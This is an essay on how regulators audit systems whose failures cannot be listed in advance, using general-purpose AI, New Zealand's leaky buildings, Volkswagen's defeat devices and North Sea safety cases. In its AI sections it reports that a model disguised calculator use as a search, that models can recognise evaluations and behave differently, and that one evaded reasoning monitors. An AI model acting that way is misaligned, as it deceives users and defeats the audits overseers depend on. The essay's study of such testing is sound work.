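# How regulators audit systems whose failure modes they cannot list in advance

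## Why an audit is hard when the failures cannot be listed

In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines a firm's systems, records or claims against a stated standard. Governments use audits to supervise food plants, aircraft, banks and other things that can hurt people, because no inspectorate has enough staff to watch everything all the time. Most safety audits start from a list of hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and failure modes, which are the ways the system can go wrong. Engineers write the list, the firm sets a control for each entry, and the auditor checks the controls.

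The method depends on someone being able to list the failures in advance. Nobody can do this for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for. Regulators have met milder forms of this problem before, such as on oil platforms and in the models that banks use. They have tried several ways of supervising a system without a complete list, with mixed results.

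### Listing failures and checking controls

Take a household water heater: a tank, an electric element and a thermostat. A short failure-mode table for it could look like this.

| Failure mode | Hazard | Control | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat sticks on | Water overheats and pressure builds | Relief valve | Valve opens in a test; date of last test |
| Insulation on the element fails | Metal parts become live | Earth connection and safety breaker | Breaker trips in a test; wiring certificate |
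| Tank wall corrodes | Hot water leaks | Anode that corrodes in place of the tank | Condition of the anode; replacement record |
| Water stays lukewarm | *Legionella* bacteria grow | Minimum setting of 60 °C | Temperature at the tank |

Each row of this table gives an auditor something to test or a record to read, and two competent auditors would mostly agree on the result.

A 1992 US rule on hazardous chemicals follows the same pattern at the scale of a factory. According to Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the firm works out what could go wrong in each process and ranks the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk. It then chooses safeguards, writes operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, and arranges a compliance audit every three years.

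*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the general sequence behind the international standards: risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The steps after identification deal only with the hazards already identified. If a hazard is missed, nobody estimates its likelihood or designs a control for it, and the auditor has no entry for it to check. An audit can therefore correctly find no faults by its own criteria a week before that hazard causes an accident.

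Even the heater's table took time to fill in. Its last row could not have been written before 1977, when microbiologists identified the bacterium that had caused a pneumonia outbreak at a Philadelphia hotel in the summer of 1976. But heaters change slowly and most are alike, so a hazard found once stays in the table, and after some decades the table is nearly complete.

### Why the list stays open for general-purpose AI

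Unlike a water heater, which has one job, general-purpose AI can perform many tasks, and its hazards vary with the task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its capacity for a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Bad medical advice, for example, has almost nothing in common with a leaked password. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that already held more than 1,000 risks associated with AI. Even a list that long would be manageable if it stopped growing, but users keep finding new uses for the models.

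Some failures go unlisted because of neglect. Ziosi and colleagues argue that decision-makers have to consider a system's foreseeable misuses as well as its intended uses, and they report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A rule could correct this neglect, but it could not make a firm list the misuses of an ability that the firm does not yet know its model has.

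Some abilities appear after a model's initial training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply afterward, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A system's abilities also depend on how people prompt it and on the tools and other software they connect to it. For example, a customer might give a model access to a payment system, a combination the developer may never have tested.

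An engineer also cannot get the list by taking the system apart. The heater's table was made by going through the components and asking how each could break. A neural network, the kind of program inside these models, consists of millions or billions of simple units whose settings come from training on data. Nobody wrote down its behaviour, and no unit has a job in the way a thermostat does. Coglianese and Crum add that a problem may stem from hardware, software, data, training or a mixture of these, so the cause can be hard to find even after a failure.

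The product also changes while the auditor is examining it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, though the categories that moved most varied more between models. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, warn that changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and other adjustments complicate the comparison. Those adjustments are part of the problem for an auditor, because they let a firm alter the product without releasing a new model.

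A model that works as an agent, taking actions on a computer for its user, may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one job, and those calls can depend on files and services the developer does not control. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour. A failure may therefore arise from the combination of model, tool and user, and an auditor who tests the model alone will miss it.

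One failure in the OpenAI study, which the researchers call calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a small deception that no risk workshop would have listed beforehand.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a search without a list of known failures would have caught calculator hacking. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated auditor to look for unfamiliar misbehaviour in the replies. When they tried this on GPT-5.1 after the fact, the procedure found calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but as they note, it is one success with a fairly common behaviour. For rarer failures, the number of conversations sampled limits what the search is likely to find.

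### What sampling can establish

Suppose a tester runs a system *n* times, independently, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use this rule to check reports of operations without complications when the sample is above 30. Drug regulators also expect the rule to be used when a side effect never appeared in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods.

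If an auditor tests 300 conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With 10,000 conversations and no failures, it could still be as high as 0.03%. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures daily.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the consequences for red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful output from a model. If a model produces a harm on 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 prompts all come back clean is under 5%. One widely used public test set has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it is good evidence against frequent harms but weak evidence against rare ones. Suppose an auditor considers harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the higher rate still has a probability of about 44%.

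Williams and colleagues give a more extreme example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of producing the failure at all, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

Kaur's remedy is a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones, which can provide far more evidence than adding more prompts. In an illustrative calculation, a single run of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. This is good advice for harms that somebody has thought of, but the tester must know which failure to look for to design such an attack, so the auditor still needs a list of possible failures.

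Another formula deals directly with failures that nobody has thought of. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a kind of event never seen before is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / *n*.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same definition, the fraction of samples that occur exactly once, to facts in a model's training data. If the *n* trials are put in random order, the last one shows something new only if its kind appears exactly once in the sample. The share of trials whose kind appears exactly once is therefore a fair estimate of how often the next trial will show something new.

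Suppose a tester samples 10,000 conversations and finds failures, including 12 kinds that appear once each. The estimated share of conversations that would show a kind of failure absent from the tests is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At 100 million conversations a day, that is about 120,000 a day. Only kinds of failure seen exactly once count toward the estimate, so finding 500 more instances of one common fault in the same 10,000 conversations would not change it.

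The figure has no safety margin built in, and a second sample of the same size might well contain 8 or 16 one-off kinds of failure where the first contained 12. The figure also depends on how the tester sorts failures, because coarse categories make the one-off kinds disappear and very fine ones make almost every failure a new kind. A firm that chooses its own categories therefore has some influence over the result. The estimate doesn't measure severity, so a new way of garbling a table counts as much as a new way of leaking medical records.

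Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied the idea to about 5,000 real sessions of AI coding agents. An AI judge and a clustering step yielded 538 kinds of failure. The chance that the next session would show a new kind began near 15% and fell slowly, and their method needed 3,045 sessions on average before it could certify that this chance was below 10%. They had to build a new method because an ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee when a tester keeps checking the number and stops as soon as it looks good, as a firm with a release date will tend to do. They also concede that no amount of sampling can bound the expected damage from an event that is too rare to show up in any test and whose harm has no ceiling.

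Both formulas assume independent trials that resemble real use. Prompts that testers write by hand to provoke failure do not meet this assumption. Past conversations come closer, but use shifts with the seasons, the news and each new tool. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently in it. Even careful forecasts can be far off. Most of the OpenAI forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the test and live environments. Attackers violate the assumption completely because they deliberately look for failures.

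### Rules on means, outcomes and management

The rules a regulator can usefully impose depend on what it can measure. Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. In their terms, technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, such as a particular valve. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a solvent, and leave the method to the firm. Management-based regulation steps in earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must find its own hazards and plan controls, and usually it must also carry out the plan and keep records that an inspector can read. However, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires a firm to draw up a plan for using less of them and have an authorised planner certify it, but does not require the firm to follow the plan.

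The most suitable type of regulation depends on how similar the regulated firms are, to each other and over time, and on how cheaply the government can measure the outcome it cares about. When firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a good method once and require everyone to use it. When the outcome is cheap to measure, the regulator can set a limit and let very different firms choose how to meet it. When firms differ and the outcome is hard to measure, neither approach works well, and the case for management-based regulation is strongest.

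Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits of management-based regulation only as potential. Firms know more than the government about their own risks, but they lack the motive to spend money on social goals or to reveal what they know. Unless the rule makes them take the goal seriously, they probably won't carry out costly plans.

Coglianese and Crum argue for regulating how firms manage the risks of general-purpose AI, because in most cases firms differ and outcomes are hard to measure. But some harms are common enough to measure. If tests resemble real use, a few hundred are enough to measure a harm that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, and a regulator could put a numerical limit on it. Ordinary testing budgets are too small to measure a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, so the regulator has to judge how the firm looks for problems and what it does when it finds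 them. The same product may need both numerical limits and rules about management.

Safety cases and model risk management are both related to management-based regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The regulator sets a goal, much as in an outcome-based rule, but the firm must search for possible failures and make the argument, which the auditor then examines. Kaur's calculations apply here because even many clean tests add little to the argument if none of them could have detected the harm in question. Model risk management is the set of practices by which banks test, approve and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. It regulates the bank's process and leaves the choice of model to the bank. Its distinctive element is validation, in which people independent of the developers check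 that a model is sound and works for its purpose.

### Four questions for every case

Regulators of buildings, car engines, offshore platforms, military aircraft, food plants, bank models, driverless cars and online platforms have all worked from incomplete lists of possible failures. We can compare their experience, and what governments are now building for AI, by asking the same four questions about each.

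1. **Who must search for hazards?** The firm knows its system best and often has the least reason to look hard. A regulator has the opposite problem. Some regimes give the job to a third party, whose fee usually comes from the firm.

2. **What evidence reaches the auditor?** It may be the system itself, raw test data, a written argument or only the firm's summary. An auditor who sees nothing except the controls on the firm's own list can confirm those controls and has little chance of noticing what the list lacks.

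3. **How does an unlisted hazard come to light, and how fast?** A deliberate search may find it before anyone comes to harm. Otherwise the news arrives through complaints, outside researchers or an accident. Speed matters more where one product reaches millions of people at once, as the figure of 120,000 conversations a day suggests.

4. **What does the method need that general-purpose AI may lack?** A method may rely on a design that stays put, on an outcome that somebody can measure, or on a stated use and setting. It may also draw on decades of accident records, which AI developers have not had time to accumulate.

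## Outcome-based standards: New Zealand's leaking homes and Volkswagen's diesel test

Outcome-based standards, which Coglianese and Lazer call performance-based rules, set a result but no method. This suits a regulator who has no complete list of failure modes. A rule that a wall must keep out rain covers leaks around windows, through balconies and by routes that nobody has discovered yet. The inspector can check whether the inside is wet without knowing how the wall fails.

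An outcome rule also lets builders switch to a cheaper or better wall as soon as somebody finds one. A regulation that prescribes a particular wall has to be amended for every new material, and builders must keep using the old wall until then. Under an outcome rule, the regulator can leave the engineering to people who know more about it.

Outcome-based standards work only if somebody measures the result accurately, and early enough to act on it. New Zealand's building regulators learned about leaking walls years too late. Car regulators measured exhaust fumes before the cars went on sale, but Volkswagen had programmed its diesels to recognise the test.

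### New Zealand's building code

New Zealand's Parliament passed a new Building Act in 1991, and the code under it came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* traces the reform to the late 1970s, when builders began to object to heavy-handed rules. The reform was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency. According to an NZ Herald article, the commission that prepared it expected lighter controls to draw more on the industry's own expertise. Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time.

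A builder could follow one of the regulator's published designs, known as acceptable solutions, or propose an "alternative solution" and show that it met the code. The code required a building's roof and outer walls to keep out any water that might damage the structure or cause "undue dampness". It gave no figure for undue dampness. The regulator, the Building Industry Authority, appointed an inquiry in February 2002. The inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that the official method for checking the windows, doors and cladding of a house ran to nine lines, most of which referred the reader to a separate test standard.

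The code set detailed criteria for structural strength. Inspectors therefore focused on structure, where they could tell a pass from a fail, and tended to avoid checking whether buildings kept water out.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that a binding rule too general to measure works more like liability after the event, so they would hardly call New Zealand's water clause a performance standard. A certifier could not tell from a set of drawings whether a building would suffer "undue dampness", but a court could easily apply the phrase once the frame had rotted.

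### Who approved the cladding

From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand, especially in the big cities. They had flat plaster-like walls, enclosed balconies and no eaves, which allowed a larger house on a small plot. Builders fixed sheets of fibre cement or coated polystyrene to a timber frame, often with no drainage gap behind them, and from 1995 they often used timber without preservative treatment. The country is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain tends to come with wind that drives water into joints. Water got behind the cladding and could not drain or dry.

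Older houses leaked too, but they usually had a backup way for the water to drain out. Hunn and colleagues traced the leaks mainly to the way people put products together, and less to a fault in any one product. They were surprised to find that some builders did not see the need for flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints around windows and doors. A checklist organised by product would have missed most of these problems.

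Before work began, a local council or a private certifier had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the plans met the code. The Act had introduced private certifiers to compete with the councils. Neither councils nor certifiers could be expected to have the skills to judge every novel wall. The Act also allowed the Authority to accredit products, which councils then had to accept. By 2002 the Authority had granted 11 accreditations, none for cladding. Several cladding makers had applied with too little evidence and then not pursued their applications, and manufacturers complained that the process was slow and costly.

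Councils relied on appraisals, chiefly from BRANZ, the country's building research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, and Hunn and colleagues knew of no appraisal that included a specific test of whether the outside of the building kept out the weather. A typical certificate stated that the product would meet the code, or contribute to meeting it, if it was designed, installed and maintained as directed. The inquiry thought this condition cancelled the assurance, since poor design and installation were what had gone wrong. Councils accepted the certificates because they lacked the resources to look further and their lawyers told them that an appraisal was sufficient grounds.

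The building code regulated how a wall performed, but the certifier's evidence was a document about a product, often based on the supplier's own sales literature. No one was required to visit the site. Few inspectors looked at the flashings before the cladding covered them, and some councils judged their staff by how quickly they issued consents.

### Why it took years to notice

The inquiry found that large parts of the frame in some houses had rotted through within two years of construction. The decay was hidden inside the walls, and almost everyone who found it had a reason to keep quiet. Owners feared for the value of their homes, and builders feared the repair bill. Many disputes ended in confidential settlements, so the public never saw evidence that could have served as a warning.

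BRANZ set up an industry group on the problem in April 2001, more than eight years after the code took effect. The minister responsible complained that the Authority had not told him about it until 30 April 2002, and the Authority's chairman apologised, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

New Zealand could have learned of the problem from abroad much earlier. Vancouver had tried to fix similar leaks with revised guidelines in 1993, and in January 1996 it imposed a moratorium on most construction with one of the cladding systems involved. North Carolina acted against the same kind of system a few months later. Hunn and colleagues describe a reluctance in New Zealand to believe that local products or practices could be seriously inadequate. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to a more structural cause. Local authorities ran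 the regulatory system separately, with weak feedback loops, so a council that had a few rotten buildings had no good way of learning that other councils had them too.

Even people looking for the damage could not measure it. A survey firm's records of 287 houses suggested that about 60% let in too much moisture, but critics called the sample unrepresentative, and a better survey might have meant cutting into people's walls. In 2002 the inquiry estimated that repairs to apartments built over the previous decade would cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million, and some interviewees thought even that was exaggerated. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 dwellings of all kinds had failed, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that repairs and related legal and other expenses would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices. Part of the gap between the two cost estimates exists because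 they cover different buildings, and much of the rest is damage that nobody could see in 2002.

### Whether the code was to blame

Hunn and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to blame the performance-based approach, though they accepted that it had made the rapid spread of the new houses possible. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today went further and argued that no leaky building complied with the code. This is a poor defence because it is true by definition. The code prohibited leaks, so every leaky building breached it, whoever had approved the plans. The same could be said of any outcome standard, however badly the authorities enforced it.

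There are better reasons to doubt that the code was the main cause. British Columbia and parts of the United States had much the same failure under different rules. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, question the common view that the crisis was a textbook failure of performance-based law. BRANZ (2020) reported that recent studies were still finding leaks in houses less than ten years old, long after the government had tightened the rules.

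Peter May, a political scientist who studied the episode, took a middle position. Layton quotes his 2003 judgement that the problems would still have arisen under the old prescriptive rules, but that officials would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis. This view fits the record best. Companies that built standard houses from well-tried details mostly avoided the trouble. The worst cases were one-off designs and apartment blocks, where the new freedom mattered most and there was the least experience to draw on.

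May explains the delay in terms of accountability. Under prescriptive rules, an inspector answers for checking the prescribed steps and a builder for following them. When a rule specifies only a result, someone must answer for that result. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) examined building, fire, food and nuclear safety regimes that had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. He found shortfalls in accountability at several levels, which can undermine the regulation and allow subtle forms of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

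A 2009 New Zealand government review found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while many builders thought the council was. When owners sued, each negligent party could be liable for the shares of those who could not pay. Builders and developers had often gone into liquidation, so councils, which can raise local taxes, paid much of the cost. The courts did not find the Building Industry Authority liable, although it had approved the private certifiers.

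The last part of the Hunn inquiry concluded that the industry was too complex to be left so much to market forces, and that owners needed stronger protection, the NZ Herald reported. Parliament replaced the Act in 2004. The new regime was still performance-based but more conservative, according to Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, and councils now had to be accredited before they could approve buildings.

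Layton argues that even a cost of NZ$11.3 billion does not show that the reform was a mistake. He converts the sum to 1991 prices, discounts later repairs at 8% a year and removes the leaks that would have happened anyway. These and some smaller adjustments reduce it to about NZ$1.4 billion. On his figures, the reform would have paid for itself if it made construction about 1.8% more productive. But he discounts the repairs and not the NZ$77 billion of building work. Treating both alike would raise the threshold to roughly 3.5%. He also leaves out illness and distress, which he acknowledges are hard to quantify. A gain of 3.5% is still possible, so the reform may have been worth having, even though it harmed some families very badly.

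### Volkswagen's diesel test

US rules on car exhaust were precise, unlike New Zealand's building rules. For most of the diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States, the limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile over the life of the car. Before a car went on sale, a technician drove it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds and measured its emissions.

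The fixed sequence made the test fair and repeatable, but also easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its pollution controls fully when these matched the official test, and at reduced effectiveness on the road. Volkswagen eventually said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

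The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, helped expose Volkswagen's cheating while looking for evidence that diesels sold under the strict American limits were clean, which it wanted to use to press Europe to do better. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The engineers reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which suggested that the instruments were accurate and that a diesel could meet the limit on the road.

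Regulators waited another 16 months for an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. They and the federal agency then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The federal agency put road emissions at up to 40 times the limit.

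Strictly speaking, regulators had already listed this kind of failure. US law banned "defeat devices" by name, and in 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled a federal case over software that raised emissions on the highway. Regulators still relied on a test that could not detect such devices. The affected cars had been on sale in America for about six years.

Afterwards, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions drivers might normally meet, but declined to describe them in advance. The European Union had been working on road tests since 2011, and from September 2017 it required new diesel models to pass a drive on public roads with portable instruments measuring their emissions. These could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, and about 1.5 times from 2020. Since 2020, another law has let the European Commission test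 cars itself and fine their makers.

New Zealand needed to inspect its buildings sooner and more often. More testing on the rollers would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its cars would have passed every time. The 3/*n* bound on a failure rate assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the roller tests did not.

### AI models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human group. Models have become much more capable since then.

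Recognising a test matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when its researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's test results, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Researchers often detect awareness from what the model writes, so they can miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so, and the reported rates are probably too low.

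The Volkswagen case differs from that of AI models in intent. In its 2017 guilty plea, the company admitted that supervisors had ordered the software because they could not build a diesel that both met the American emissions limit and would sell. Nobody has shown that an AI developer programmed a model to behave well only in tests. A model's ability to recognise a test seems to come with general skill at working out what a piece of text is and where it came from. Some of the change in behaviour may be innocent, as when a model treats an obviously staged emergency as an exercise.

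This makes the regulator's job harder in one respect. Prosecutors could read Volkswagen's emails, and engineers at other firms could see their peers going to prison. With a model, there may be no email to find and no line of code to remove, and the developer may know no more than the auditor. Punishment can still deter a firm from training its model to the test, but it cannot prevent a model from developing an ability that nobody intended.

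The remedy applies better to AI models. Measuring a car on the road works whether its maker cheated or made an honest mistake, and the same is true of measuring a model in use. Tests built from real conversations, like those of Williams and colleagues, should also give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do, although an agent's tools and files are harder to fake convincingly than a chat.

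### Outcome limits for general-purpose AI

Coglianese and Crum accept that performance standards can work for AI with a single, well-defined job, but they doubt that such standards can do much for multifunctional AI, their term for models that serve many purposes. Their example is a restaurant that uses a model to take orders. A regulator could set a standard for taking orders accurately. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergies, that standard does not cover the answers, even though a mistake could kill someone.

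Coglianese and Crum's objection challenges the main argument for outcome standards, which is that they free the regulator from listing the ways a system can fail. She still has to list the results she will not accept. For an outside wall, the main one is water getting in. For a general-purpose model, the list of bad results is about as open as the list of failure modes, because each new use brings its own. They add that the regulator needs a way to monitor compliance, which can be very difficult even for a problem she has foreseen. Where the law makes firms publish test results, firms may find ways to score well without doing as much about the real problem. Coglianese and Crum conclude that in many cases, perhaps most, performance standards will be as infeasible for multifunctional AI as detailed prescriptions.

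People use general-purpose models for particular tasks, many of which have countable results. Coglianese and Crum themselves mention legal research tools that check citations. Suppose a regulator allowed one invented citation per 1,000 answers. An auditor could draw 3,000 answers at random from the tool's live records and look up every citation. If none was invented, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate at no more than one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The work would take a few clerks a few weeks. The model would have few signs of an audit to detect, because it would have given the answers to real customers before the auditor chose them. Supervisors already count results when they compare crash rates for driverless cars, or check a bank model's forecasts against what later happened.

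This seems right, though incomplete, and it is a reason for regulators to set numerical limits where a use is stable and errors show quickly. A limit works for citations because anyone can check a citation the same day. If the same tool gave poor advice on drafting wills, the mistakes would come to light one family at a time as clients died, perhaps decades later. A limit on wrong advice would then help an auditor about as little as the ban on undue dampness helped New Zealand building inspectors.

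## Safety cases: North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, and the Nimrod aircraft

An offshore oil platform can run for 20 years without a serious fire and then burn down in one night. A regulator cannot usefully set a limit on deaths that come so rarely and all at once. From the 1990s, British regulators instead required each operator to argue in a document called a safety case that its platform was safe enough, and they did not let the platform run until they accepted the argument. The Ministry of Defence later asked for safety cases for its aircraft, but no outside regulator examined them. In 2006 a fire killed 14 people on a Nimrod whose safety case listed the hazard but did not include a proper assessment of it.

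### The Piper Alpha fire

On the evening of 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a large platform in the British part of the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought the disaster most likely began when workers restarted a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance and put a loose cover in its place. In his account, fuel leaked past the cover and exploded, and about 20 minutes later the fire burst a pipe carrying gas from a neighbouring platform.

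Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, quotes Cullen's finding that their inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". The inspectors had missed faults that were easy to see. Cullen partly blamed staff shortages and poor guidance, but he also doubted that such inspections could ever test how well a company managed safety. An inspector can see a corroded valve, but is unlikely to see one shift fail to tell the next about a missing valve unless it happens during the visit.

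After Cullen reported in 1990, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Its new Offshore Safety Division opened in April 1991 (Barrell, 1992). Cullen had made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Ministers made the regulations in November 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run a platform in British waters without an accepted case.

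### What the operator has to show

The operator starts by looking for anything that could cause a major accident. The 1992 regulations named several kinds of major accident, including fires, explosions, loss of stability and helicopter crashes. They also covered any other event at work that killed or seriously injured five or more people. This catch-all defines an accident by its result, so an operator cannot leave out a hazard merely because the law does not mention it.

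For each hazard, the operator estimates the risk, chooses controls and explains the choice. It also describes how it manages safety from day to day, including how it trains key staff, supervises contractors and hands over between shifts. The regulator's specialists then read the case and can demand changes or refuse it. Once they accept it, the case becomes the standard for later audits, in which inspectors visit the platform to check that the controls it describes are in place and working. Hopkins (2012), an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, warns in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that without such visits the case may be no more than unused paperwork.

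The operator must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Hopkins gives the leading legal interpretation, which is that a company must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to Steinzor, British guidance valued a life at £1 million and multiplied that by six to allow for the gross disproportion. Suppose better gas detectors would prevent an expected 0.02 deaths a year on a platform with 20 years left to run, or 0.4 deaths in all. The operator would have to install them if they cost less than £2.4 million (0.4 × £6 million).

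The guidance also set the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker at 1 in 1,000 a year. At that rate, a workforce of 200 would average one death every five years.

For hazards missing from the operator's list, British law relies on a general duty. Hopkins explains that an operator cannot defend itself by saying it searched for hazards if the search was plainly inadequate and missed something a reasonable operator would have found. This gives operators a reason to search thoroughly. The duty does not cover hazards that no reasonable operator would have found.

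### A safety case for a gas leak

The reasoning in a safety case usually has three parts: a claim, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The scheme comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described it in the 1950s. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard developed ways of drawing such arguments as diagrams in the 1990s.

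In an invented example, an operator's main claim is that the risk from a gas leak in a platform's compressor room is as low as reasonably practicable. The operator supports it with five smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks are rare | Most leaks start at joints and seals, which the crew checks every month | Inspection log; number of leaks in ten years |
| Detectors raise the alarm before the gas can explode | They stand where the airflow carries leaking gas | Smoke trials; detector tests |
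| Valves cut off the gas within 30 seconds | Too little gas then remains in the pipes to burn through the wall | Valve closing times; fire calculation |
| Everyone can reach shelter in time | The fire wall holds for 60 minutes, and the slowest drill took 15 | Wall certificate; drill times |
| No further precaution is reasonably practicable | Every other option costs far more than the reduction in risk would justify | List of options with costs |

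This table gives the operator's reasons for thinking the controls are enough, which the water heater's table in the first section did not. An auditor can challenge those reasons. She might ask whether the smoke trials took place on a calm day, since wind could carry gas away from the detectors. She might also notice that the fire calculation assumes only gas from the compressor room feeds the fire, whereas on Piper Alpha much of the fuel came through pipes from other platforms.

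### The regulator's evaluation of its own scheme

The first official assessment, the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), came out before the transition had ended. It combined two studies by the regulator's staff with three by researchers from Aberdeen University, who surveyed 21 companies about their management and costs and collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers.

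The regulator's staff added up the operators' estimates of the risk to workers on 13 installations whose safety cases gave usable figures for before and after planned improvements. The total was four expected deaths a year before the improvements and 1.19 after, a fall of about 70%.

The operators and their contractors calculated both figures rather than counting actual deaths, and the second figure covered work that was not yet finished. The 13 installations held about 8% of the offshore workforce, and the staff chose them because the data were available. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, and their owners were already modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons. The calculations also covered only hazards that the operators had identified, so they could not show whether the scheme was good at finding new ones.

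Even a real fall in deaths would have been hard to attribute to the regulations. The fire had frightened the industry, and companies had begun to change their platforms before the law required it. A 1989 rule had already made them fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines. Of the 21 companies, nine said the safety case rules had directly affected how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The Health and Safety Executive acknowledged all this and wrote that firmer conclusions would have to wait for later data.

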